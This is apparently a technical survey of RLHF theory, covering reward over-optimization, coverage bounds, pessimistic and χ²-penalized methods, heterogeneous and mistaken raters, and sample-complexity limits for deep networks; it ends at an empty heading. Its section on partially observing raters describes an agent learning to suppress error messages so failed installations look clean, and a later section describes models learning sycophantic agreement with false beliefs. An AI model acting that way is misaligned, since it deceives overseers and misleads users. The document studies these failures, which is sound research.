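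A reward model with a small average error can still produce a bad policy if it overrates a bad response that is rare under the reference policy. Suppose τ = 0.05 and a response has a reference probability of one in a million. Its true reward is one unit below that of all the others, but the reward model places it one unit above them. This adds only 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the average error. By the formula for the optimal policy, however, the response's odds rise by a factor of e^20, or about 490 million, so the trained policy chooses it 99.8 per cent of the time. The penalty for moving all probability to a response with reference probability p is τ ln(1/p), which is 0.69 here. As p shrinks, this penalty grows only logarithmically, while the largest error on the response consistent with a given average error grows as 1/p.

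*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in terms of the KL divergence. By its formula, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference policy can give a response a probability of 10%, about 22,000 times the probability the reference policy gives it. A developer who sees a small KL divergence therefore can't conclude that the reward model is still accurate on the new responses.

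### Three sources of error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between two values of the same policy. One is the penalized score that a developer computes from sampled responses with the learned reward. The other is what the policy would get under the true reward, averaged over all prompts. They split the gap into three parts:

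gap ≤ sampling error + reward-shift error + KL-clipping error.

The sampling error comes from using n prompts and K responses to each. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

(1 + 2τc) · ( √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nK)) ),

where c is a cap on the KL penalty for a single response. For 31,000 fresh prompts, one response each, τ = 0.05, c = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.034. The figure applies to a policy fixed before the prompts were drawn. For a policy chosen with their help, Tang and colleagues prove a PAC-Bayes version, in which the penalty depends on how far the choice departs from a prior. Picking the best of 100 saved versions of the policy raises the bound from 0.034 to 0.050.

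The clipping error arises because developers estimate the KL divergence by averaging ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over samples, and often cap the values at ±c to keep training stable. Capping changes the objective, so more data doesn't remove this error. A lower cap reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error. In the example, the sum of the two bounds is smallest when the cap affects about 3.4 per cent of responses.

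The reward-shift error is at most the product of the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution and a coverage coefficient C. To compute C, divide each response's probability under the policy by its probability in the training data, then take the root mean square of this ratio over the training distribution. The bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because the reward model's average error on the policy's responses equals the training average of the error multiplied by this ratio.

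Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the policy puts half its weight on responses that together have a training probability of 10⁻⁴. These responses are 5,000 times as likely under the policy as in training. They contribute 5,000² × 10⁻⁴, or 2,500, to the average squared ratio, and the rest contribute almost nothing. C is the square root of this average, about 50, so the bound on the reward-shift error is about 50 × 0.1 = 5. Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1, so the error can't exceed 1 and the bound is vacuous.

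The reward model in this example could still be wrong by a full unit on the rare responses, which would add only 0.0001 to a mean squared error of 0.01. The policy's average score would then be too high by as much as 0.55. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would require a root-mean-square error of 0.002, or about 2,500 times as many comparisons at the usual 1/√n rate.

A developer can't easily calculate either factor. Tang and colleagues note that the reward error can't normally be determined from preference labels. The coverage coefficient is hard to estimate because rare responses can dominate it. If the training responses came from the reference policy and the prompts are the same, C² is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the trained policy. A developer can calculate this ratio for any response, since both probabilities are available from the language models, but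 a sample may miss the responses with the largest ratios. For example, a response that the trained policy gives one time in a million, and that is a billion times as likely as under the reference policy, adds 1,000 to the average, and a sample of 10,000 responses would almost certainly miss it.

### Pessimism about untested responses

The greedy policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that its expected regret need not shrink to zero as more comparisons are collected. Their Theorem 3.9 constructs a problem with four responses and linear rewards in which that regret is at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons n above 1.

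A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose all comparisons but one are between responses A and B, and A is slightly better. The last comparison is between B and C, which is one unit worse than B. The rater prefers C with a probability of 27 per cent. When that happens, the maximum-likelihood estimate makes C's reward about as high as the assumptions allow, and if they allow a high enough reward, the greedy policy picks C. Another million comparisons of A with B would not change this, so the expected regret stays above 0.27.

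The remedy is to subtract from each estimate a margin for its uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues take the set of all reward weights that the estimation lemma leaves plausible. They score each policy by the lowest average reward it would have under any weights in this set, and choose the policy with the highest such score. For linear rewards the score has a closed form:

(φ̄ − v)·θ̂ − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖.

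φ̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, θ̂ contains the estimated weights, and f is the error bound from the lemma. The vector v is a point of comparison, such as the features of a typical response. It is there because raters' choices only reveal differences in reward. The second term is the margin. In the simple case, it shrinks as 1/√n for A relative to B. For C it stays constant however large n becomes, because C still has just one comparison.

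Theorem 3.2 bounds the regret of the resulting policy by a constant times f · Λ, where Λ is the norm in the formula above, evaluated for the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights are in the plausible set, so no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true value. The chosen policy's pessimistic score is at least as high as the best policy's. Its true value therefore falls short of the best policy's by at most the amount that the pessimistic score underestimates the best policy's value. That amount is small if the comparisons cover the best policy's responses well, even if they cover bad policies poorly.

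For a fixed reward range and a fixed Λ, the regret falls as √(d/n), where d is the number of features. Theorem 3.10 shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate. For any Λ of at least 2, given enough data, every algorithm has a regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage coefficient is at most Λ. Doubling Λ thus quadruples the number of comparisons required for the same regret.

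Whether a developer can check the coverage condition depends on which policy they want to compare the trained policy with. Σ is computed from the data, so with fixed features anyone can calculate the coefficient Λ for a given policy. The theorem uses Λ for the best policy, which nobody knows, but it also holds with any other policy in its place. A developer could therefore compute a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of, say, a policy that imitates expert answers, although this wouldn't show that either policy is good.

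Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and suggest that the KL penalty serves as a rough substitute. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* finds that when the true reward is not linear in the features, the bound for RLHF gains a constant error that more data cannot remove. It also finds that a suitable choice of τ can make DPO's extra error vanish, provided DPO's policy class still contains the best penalized policy.

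### A penalty that tracks uncertainty

Seeking a form of pessimism that works with large models, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence. KL averages the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's responses, while the χ² divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself, written C^π. In the earlier example, half the policy's weight lies on responses that are 5,000 times as likely as under π_ref. These add about 4.3 to the KL divergence but 2,500 to C^π. The square root of 2,500 is 50, the same factor by which the policy could magnify the reward model's error. A penalty on C^π therefore rises with the error that the policy may be exploiting.

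In DPO, the reward is τ · ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. The new algorithm, χ²-preference optimization or χPO, uses

τ · ( π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref) )

plus a constant, and otherwise fits the comparisons in much the same way. The logarithm remains for technical reasons, to keep every probability above zero. The change limits how far the ideal policy can move. With rewards between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.05, the KL penalty lets a response become up to 490 million times as likely as under the reference policy. The mixed penalty caps the increase at about 21 times. A harmful response with a reference probability of one in a million could then rise to at most one in 50,000.

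A stronger penalty also holds back good responses. The bound for χPO contains a bias that grows in proportion to τ and an over-optimization term that grows as 1/τ. With the best choice of τ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret relative to a policy π* is at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C^(π*) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n ).

R is the range of the true reward, V is the range of the rewards that the policies in the class Π imply, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. For R = 1, V = 2, 2^100 policies, C^(π*) = 10, δ = 0.05 and a tolerated regret of 0.1, the bound is about 16 million comparisons, times an unstated constant. Here too, the required number of comparisons grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, through a factor of e^(4R).

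The bound is attractive because its only coverage term is C^(π*). The data must contain, in reasonable proportion, the kinds of response that the comparison policy π* would give, a condition called single-policy coverage (or single-policy concentrability). Guarantees for greedy methods require all-policy coverage, so the data must also represent every bad policy that the optimizer might choose by mistake. Single-policy coverage is a much weaker requirement, but it also gives a weaker guarantee. If excellent responses are missing from the data, C^(π*) is enormous for any policy that gives them, and the theorem guarantees only that the learned policy compares well with more ordinary policies.

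Huang and colleagues construct an example in which χPO's regret falls as 1/√n, while DPO's falls only as 1/ln n for every choice of τ. Ignoring constants, reaching a regret of 0.1 takes 100 comparisons with χPO and 22,000 with DPO. Reaching 0.01 takes 10,000 with χPO and about 10^43 with DPO.

Their summarization experiment compares win rates for two penalty strengths and different numbers of passes over the data. The results are less dramatic at normal settings.

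| τ | Passes | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row uses the usual setting for DPO, and the 0.7-point difference there is well within the noise. With a weak penalty, DPO collapses but χPO doesn't. The experiment supports the claim that χPO tolerates poor settings much better than DPO, but not that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO. χPO also still over-optimizes, since its win rate at τ = 0.05 falls by eight points between the second and fourth pass.

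A developer can estimate C^π for the trained policy, subject to the difficulty with rare responses already described, but can't estimate C^(π*) because the best policy is unknown. This also affects training, because the best τ depends on C^(π*), and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose τ from data. A default τ gives a guarantee against all comparison policies at once, but the bound then contains the square of C^(π*), which means ten times as many comparisons when C^(π*) = 10.

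### Faster rates under a KL penalty

The bounds for pessimism and χPO require a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² for a regret of ε. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reaches 1/ε by measuring regret differently, as the shortfall in the penalized objective, which is the true reward minus τ times the KL divergence. Because the penalty gives this objective a smoothly curved maximum, a small error in the estimated reward lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the error. With n comparisons, the squared error falls as 1/n, and so does the regret. Reducing regret from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

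Zhao and colleagues get this rate with a pessimistic algorithm under single-policy coverage. They also prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient of the best penalized policy. For penalties that curve more strongly than KL, such as the χ² divergence, they reach the 1/ε rate with no coverage condition.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) determines almost completely how strong the penalty must be in a simple setting, with finite lists of S prompts and A responses and noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Leaving out logarithms, the regret is SAC/(τn) if the penalty strength τ is at least √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) if τ is smaller. C is now the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best penalized policy and its probability under the reference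 policy. Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm does better in either case.

With SAC = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the fast rate applies when τ is at least 0.1. At τ = 0.5, the regret is about 0.02, compared with 0.1 under a weak penalty. At τ = 0.05, the fast rate requires at least 400,000 samples.

These figures are for regret against the best penalized policy, which can itself have a low true reward. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 1 per cent, and all the others have a reward of 0. With τ = 0.5, the best penalized policy gives the good response 7 per cent of the time, so its regret in true reward is 0.93, although its penalized regret is zero by definition. In this example, the fast rate describes quick convergence to a policy only slightly better than the reference model.

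Lowering τ brings the target closer to the policy with the highest true reward, but it also cancels the improvement in sample complexity. The penalty reduces the target's true reward by at most τ times the KL divergence between the highest-reward policy and the reference. To keep this bound below ε, τ must shrink in proportion to ε. The required number of samples is proportional to 1/(τε), so it again grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

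*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that a KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary for the 1/ε rate. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Zhu and colleagues about greedy policies. Their greedy policy puts all its probability on one response. With a KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as under the reference policy, so a single mistaken estimate does limited damage. For penalized regret below ε, the paper's bound requires

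(6/τ) · e^(2/τ + 1) · C · ln(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures how well the data cover the reference policy's own responses.

This is the one coverage condition that a developer can satisfy by design. If both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy, C is 1 when computed from the sampling probabilities. The paper instead uses the frequencies in the dataset, which would make C infinite whenever a possible response is missing. Even when C is 1, the exponential factor can make the bound very large. For 2^100 reward functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.3 million comparisons at τ = 0.5 and about 6 × 10^22 at τ = 0.05.

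Checking coverage is harder for the pessimistic algorithms. Zhao and colleagues explain that one can estimate how well the data cover a response by counting how often it occurs in a finite setting, or by using the covariance of the features when rewards are linear. For neural networks they point only to heuristics. Even a perfect measure of coverage for individual responses would not show which responses the best penalized policy would give, because that depends on the true reward.

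### Collecting data during training

Song and colleagues argue that the fresh responses a policy produces during RLHF help even when no human labels them. The algorithm can use them to measure the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy where it matters, on the policy's own output. DPO trains only on a fixed dataset, and the policy it learns can have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

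Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means that no possible policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Since a policy could give any one response with certainty, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. With 10^470 possible responses, C is at least 10^470. RLHF needs a weaker condition, because the ratio only has to be bounded for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Some finite C always satisfies this condition, but their calculation shows that C can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence, so it remains an assumption that C is small enough for the bound to be useful.

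Their algorithm, HyPO, combines the two methods by fitting the comparisons as DPO does and using unlabelled responses from the current policy to control the KL divergence. It did better than DPO on summarization and on general chat benchmarks.

New labels help more, because they can correct the reward itself. If a policy drifts towards a response that is overrated in the existing data, the next batch of comparisons will contain that response, and raters can rank it lower. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple version of this process. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, raters compare them, and DPO updates the policy on that batch alone.

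A large enough batch of comparisons brings the policy into a region around the target where every policy covers the target's responses better than the starting policy did. The next batch of the same size is therefore more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Reaching an error of ε takes about ln(1/ε) rounds and C · ln(1/ε) comparisons in total, where C is the coverage coefficient of the region around the target that contains the starting policy. Kim and colleagues prove that any method restricted to comparisons from the starting policy needs about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. If C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the totals are about 4,600 and 10 million comparisons respectively, ignoring constants.

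Even with online collection, the first batch has to contain about C comparisons, and in the worst case C grows exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. If the starting policy almost never gives a good response, no comparison will include one. For linear models, Kim and colleagues propose choosing some of the first batch's responses by a formula that spreads them over the feature space. This removes the dependence on C and lets training finish in two rounds.

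Their theory assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that the target policy belongs to a linear class, and that its responses vary in every feature direction. Collecting new human labels in every round is slow and expensive, so in practice another AI model often compares the responses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly training a policy on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting. The policy may converge quickly to what that annotator prefers.

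A developer can't calculate the required batch size in advance, because C depends on the unknown target. But with online collection, unlike with a fixed dataset, each new batch consists of the current policy's own responses. Before training on a batch, the developer can therefore test how well the reward model, or the reward that a DPO policy implies, predicts raters' choices on it. If the predictions are much worse than on the earlier data, the policy has moved beyond what those data cover. Nobody has compared responses from the policy that the final update produces, but if the theory applies, that policy differs little from the one before.

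## What the estimate converges to when raters differ or err

Almost all the bounds so far assume that one true reward function generated the labels. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of raters value response A two units above response B, while the other 40 per cent value B four units above A. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own values. The first group then chooses A 88.1 per cent of the time and the second group 1.8 per cent of the time, so A's share of all comparisons won is

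0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536.

If a developer fits a single reward function, the estimated advantage for A converges to ln(0.536/0.464), or about +0.14. The true difference, averaged over raters, is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so the estimate has the wrong sign even if the raters represent the users perfectly.

More labels make this worse. With 100 comparisons, B still comes out ahead by luck about one time in five. With 1,000, this happens about one time in a hundred. With 10,000, it almost never happens, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.18. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, training with a KL penalty of strength τ = 0.05 produces a policy that gives A about 95 per cent of the time. Held-out comparisons would not reveal a problem either, because A wins 53.6 per cent of them, as the model predicts.

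The error arises because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Doubling the strength of a rater's preference from two units to four raises the chance of choosing the favorite only from 88 to 98 per cent. If the minority valued B forty units above A, the estimate would fall only to +0.11, while the average difference would be −14.8.

With more than two responses, a single reward function may not fit the choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues' result on average mismatch implies that the estimate then converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to those probabilities on the compared pairs. The slope of the average loss is zero at that model, so the usual proof still bounds the estimation error, now measured from the closest model instead of from a true reward.

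### Hidden context and Borda count

In the example, the learner doesn't know which group a rater belongs to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, a lapse of judgement or the rater's instructions.

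With unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and an unrestricted reward function, a Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. Borda count is an old voting rule, and some of its known oddities carry over. For instance, raters can help their favorite response by ranking its main rival below responses they consider worse, which lowers the rival's count.

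The ranking of two responses can also depend on a third. Suppose the example includes a response C, which the majority places five units below B and the minority places halfway between A and B. C has the lowest average value of the three. A beats C 65 per cent of the time and B beats C 95 per cent of the time, so the Borda counts are now 59 per cent for A and 71 per cent for B. The learned ranking puts B first, although the raters value A and B the same as before.

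Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imagined college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that omit the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. A minority badly needs that information. The comparisons record how many users prefer each answer but very little about how much the choice matters to them, so the chatbot learns to omit the grant.

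The learned order matches the order of average utilities if the hidden context adds independent, identically distributed deviations to every response's value and their distribution meets a mild condition. But no algorithm can always recover that order from comparisons alone. The win rate in the 60/40 example would be the same if everyone valued A 0.14 units above B, and A would then have the higher average utility.

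One of their experiments used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 per cent of the time, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer. A model trained on both kinds of labels, with no record of which criterion a rater had applied, picked the more helpful answer fairly well but scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time.

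### How far the result can fall short of average utility

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss. It puts all raters' utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1 and defines β as the number of Bradley-Terry units that the full scale covers. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. If β is 4 in the 60/40 example, the majority's utilities are 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and the minority's are 0 for A and 1 for B. The average utility is then 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.33.

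Other populations are worse. If each rater contributes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.07 for β = 4 and 5.0 for β = 10.

The proof constructs a population whose choices don't reveal which response has the highest average utility. For β = 4, let 2 per cent of raters give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 98 per cent give the special response 0 and all others 0.01. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel, so every response wins half its comparisons against every other. The special response has about 2.07 times the average utility of any other, but an algorithm given only these comparisons can only guess which response it is.

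RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the formula above. At β = 4, RLHF is therefore guaranteed 23 per cent of the best average utility, minus a statistical error. More comparisons shrink that error roughly as 1/√n but don't raise the 23 per cent.

With a KL constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. Suppose raters compare responses A and B almost only with a third response, C. The reward model then fits the comparisons with C well but can get the order of A and B wrong. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the trained policy is left with A and B, where the fit is worst. This construction requires the compared responses to come from a distribution very different from the reference policy's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the two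 distributions match.

These results use average utility as the standard, a disputable choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging also requires a unit of utility to mean the same for everyone. The Bradley-Terry model defines that unit by how consistently a rater chooses, so a rater who reads carefully can appear to have strong preferences.

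### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters with identical values can still bias the estimate if they all make the same mistake. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of a system's behavior, such as the log of a software installation. A rater forms a belief about what happened and chooses according to the expected value under that belief. If the same behavior always produces the same log, RLHF with unlimited comparisons yields a policy that maximizes how good its behavior looks to the raters.

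In one of their examples, an agent can redirect error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Suppose, for illustration, that skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −3, and a failure with a hidden error −4. If a rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure, the rater values the silent log at −0.4. The estimated advantage of hiding the error then converges to +2.6, although the true advantage is −1. Only raters who put the chance of a hidden failure above 75 per cent would teach the agent to leave the error visible.

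Raters can also err by being too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation prints nothing by default, so raters who suspect that the agent skipped it reward the agent for printing a long log, even though they would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues call this pattern overjustification and the earlier one deceptive inflation. They prove that a policy that only appears optimal to raters must show at least one of the two patterns when compared with any truly optimal policy that does not appear optimal.

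A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could only partly correct for them. For example, when an agent installs software successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The raters' choices therefore reveal only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values, and a reward function that strongly favors suppression can fit all the data. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the simulated rater's beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. They also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated values.

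### Raters who reward agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users when they are wrong, may also come from the labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes prompts that contain a false belief. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices and data are unlimited, the learned reward favors agreement, on average, exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive. Because the condition averages log-odds, a few comparisons in which raters strongly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement.

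Optimization can turn a slight bias into a large one. Suppose raters choose the response that agrees with the false belief 55 per cent of the time, which gives that response a reward advantage of 0.2, and the reference model agrees with the belief in 10 per cent of its answers. The best policy for the learned reward then agrees 86 per cent of the time at τ = 0.05 and 14 per cent at τ = 0.5.

Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt. The agreeing responses got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers strengthened whichever tendency the reward model had, increasing agreement with the error on those prompts and reducing it on the others.

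The preference data themselves show a weaker and less uniform effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three datasets validated the user's claims. They computed how often the preferred response was more validating than the other, minus how often it was less validating.

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
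|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the validation that raters prefer is for claims that deserve it, which weakens the simple account that raters like flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts and clearly prefer answers that validate invalid moral claims. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, although the three datasets differ in many other ways. A reward model could learn the cruder rule that agreement is good even from a dataset that rewards agreement only where it is appropriate.

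### Noise and bias

Random mistakes are much less harmful than systematic ones. *ROPO* (2024) shows that if each label has the same probability η, below one half, of reversing what the rater meant, a response that should win with probability P wins with probability P + (1 − 2P)η. This moves every win probability, and therefore every Borda count, towards one half by the same proportion, so the ranking does not change.

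With a flip rate of η = 0.2, a response with a one-unit advantage wins 64 per cent of comparisons instead of 73. Its lead over an even split shrinks by 40 per cent, so establishing which response is better takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²). The estimated advantage converges to 0.57 instead of 1, and more labels alone do not remove this error. A developer who knows η can correct the estimate for the flips, and the only remaining effect of the noise is that more labels are needed. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known flip rate in its theory and tunes the rate by cross-validation in practice.

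A flip rate of 20 per cent is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. If they had settled preferences and made independent mistakes, a flip rate of 20 per cent would produce this level of agreement. But the sample is small, and some of the inconsistency may be randomness that the Bradley-Terry model already includes.

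Bias depends on what the responses contain. Suppose two responses are equally good, but raters choose the more agreeable one 55 per cent of the time. Bias then shifts the estimate by about 0.2 in log-odds, and chance typically adds an error of about 2/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The two errors are about equal at 100 comparisons, but by 10,000 the chance error has fallen to about 0.02 while the bias remains 0.2.

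Discarding labels that raters disagree on doesn't remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about working conditions, which can affect all raters in the same way without reducing their agreement. Test labels from the same raters have the same bias.

Correcting a bias in the labels requires information from outside them. For the bias toward agreement, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the policy that keeps it from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the reference model does. This change amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree. To apply it, the developer needs to know which prompts contain false beliefs and needs a reliable way to detect agreement. The policy may also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

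### Remedies and what they assume

If the developer knows each rater's group, the 60/40 problem is easy to solve. Separate fits for the two groups converge to +2 and −4, and weighting them by group size gives −0.4. Without group labels, the developer has to infer the types from the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons can't identify the distribution of rater types, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labels express no real preference, in which case there may be no stable types to infer.

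Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A cautious developer can then rank responses by a low percentile of that distribution, which penalizes responses that do badly on some hidden criterion. In the experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness labels, this reduced the preference for harmful answers from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The method treats the scores of the two responses in a pair as independent draws, although the same rater judges both. It is also still subject to the theorem that comparisons alone do not determine average utility.

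*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) assumes that the system knows each user's groups, which may overlap, and can answer different users differently. Its algorithm meets the distortion limit of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once. If almost all members of a group share a favorite response and the policy is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership carries no information about preferences, the original limit still applies at every sample size.

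Their bound has explicit constants. For one prompt with ten possible responses, twenty groups (the smallest with 5 per cent of users) and δ = 0.05, about 17 million comparisons are enough to ensure that no fixed alternative beats the learned policy more than 55 per cent of the time in any group. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

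Richer feedback can supply the missing information about how strong preferences are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the time a rater takes to choose. In its model, evidence accumulates at random around a drift proportional to the rater's utility difference, and the rater decides when the total reaches a fixed threshold in either direction. Strong preferences therefore produce fast choices. In the 60/40 example, the minority would answer in about 63 per cent of the time the majority needs. Weighting choices by response time gives an estimate that converges to the average utility difference, so the distortion falls to 1, even if each anonymous rater answers only once.

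This requires all raters to have the same threshold, meaning that they are equally cautious. The theorem also guarantees convergence only in the limit and does not give a sufficient number of labels. On data from 98 people choosing between smaller immediate and larger delayed payments, the new estimate's cosine similarity to the average of individually fitted preferences was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement is small, and the task is much simpler than comparing two long answers, where much of the recorded time would be spent reading.

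Nash learning from human feedback has a different target: a policy that no permitted alternative beats more than half the time in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it attains the lowest possible worst-case distortion, with or without a KL constraint. The guarantee still assumes that every individual follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same β. In the 60/40 example, Nash learning without a constraint also chooses A, because A wins most comparisons. Nash learning therefore has a better worst case than RLHF, but it doesn't recover the intensity of preferences.

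*Beyond RLHF* (2025) drops reward maximization and treats alignment as learning a target language model from comparisons. It proves that the KL divergence from the target falls as 1/n. The proof assumes that the target exists, belongs to the policy class, and generates the labels so that the odds of preferring one response to another equal the ratio of their probabilities under the target, raised to a power γ. The comparisons must also cover the target's responses. In the 60/40 example with γ = 0.1, this rule implies a target that gives A 81 per cent of the time. The method would converge quickly to that policy, even though it usually gives A, the response with the lower average value.

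## Whether the bounds carry over to deep networks trained on text

Most theorems about estimating rewards assume fixed features and an exact best fit to the comparisons. Training a language model breaks both assumptions. Gradient descent changes the features as it adjusts the model's billions of weights, and developers usually stop it before it reaches a best fit.

A developer could keep the features fixed by freezing the network and fitting only a new last layer. The bounds for linear rewards would then apply only if the true reward were a weighted sum of exactly those features, and there is no particular reason to expect that. A guarantee for a network whose weights are all trained needs a different approach.

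### Counting weights

The finite-class bound applies to any network stored on a computer. If a network has 4 billion weights of 16 bits each, the class contains 2^(6.4 × 10^10) networks, so ln|H| is about 4.4 × 10^10. For ε = 0.01, the bound requires about 4 × 10^12 examples if some network in the class makes no errors, and about 9 × 10^14 if none does. With InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, the bound limits the gap between training error and true error only to 820, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

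A more refined theory replaces the number of weights with the smoothness of the function to be learned. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove such a result for networks trained on pairwise comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of d input numbers, and that training finds the network of a given size that makes the recorded choices most probable. With N comparisons, their bound on the regret of always picking the highest-scoring response shrinks in proportion to

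N^(−β/((d + 2β)(3 − 2α))).

Here β measures the smoothness of the reward function, roughly how many times it can be differentiated. α lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when raters seldom see the best response as nearly tied with another. The bound shrinks much faster with more comparisons when preferences are clear. With d = 10 and β = 2, halving it takes about two million times as many comparisons if α is 0, but only 128 times as many if α is close to 1.

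Text has far more than ten dimensions. If each prompt and response is represented as a vector of 768 numbers, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, halving the bound takes about 10^116 times as many comparisons, even with α close to 1. This theorem covers deep networks trained on human choices, but at that dimension it has no practical use. A better rate might hold if preferences depended on only a few properties of a text, but a developer would have to justify that assumption.

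### Networks that can fit noise

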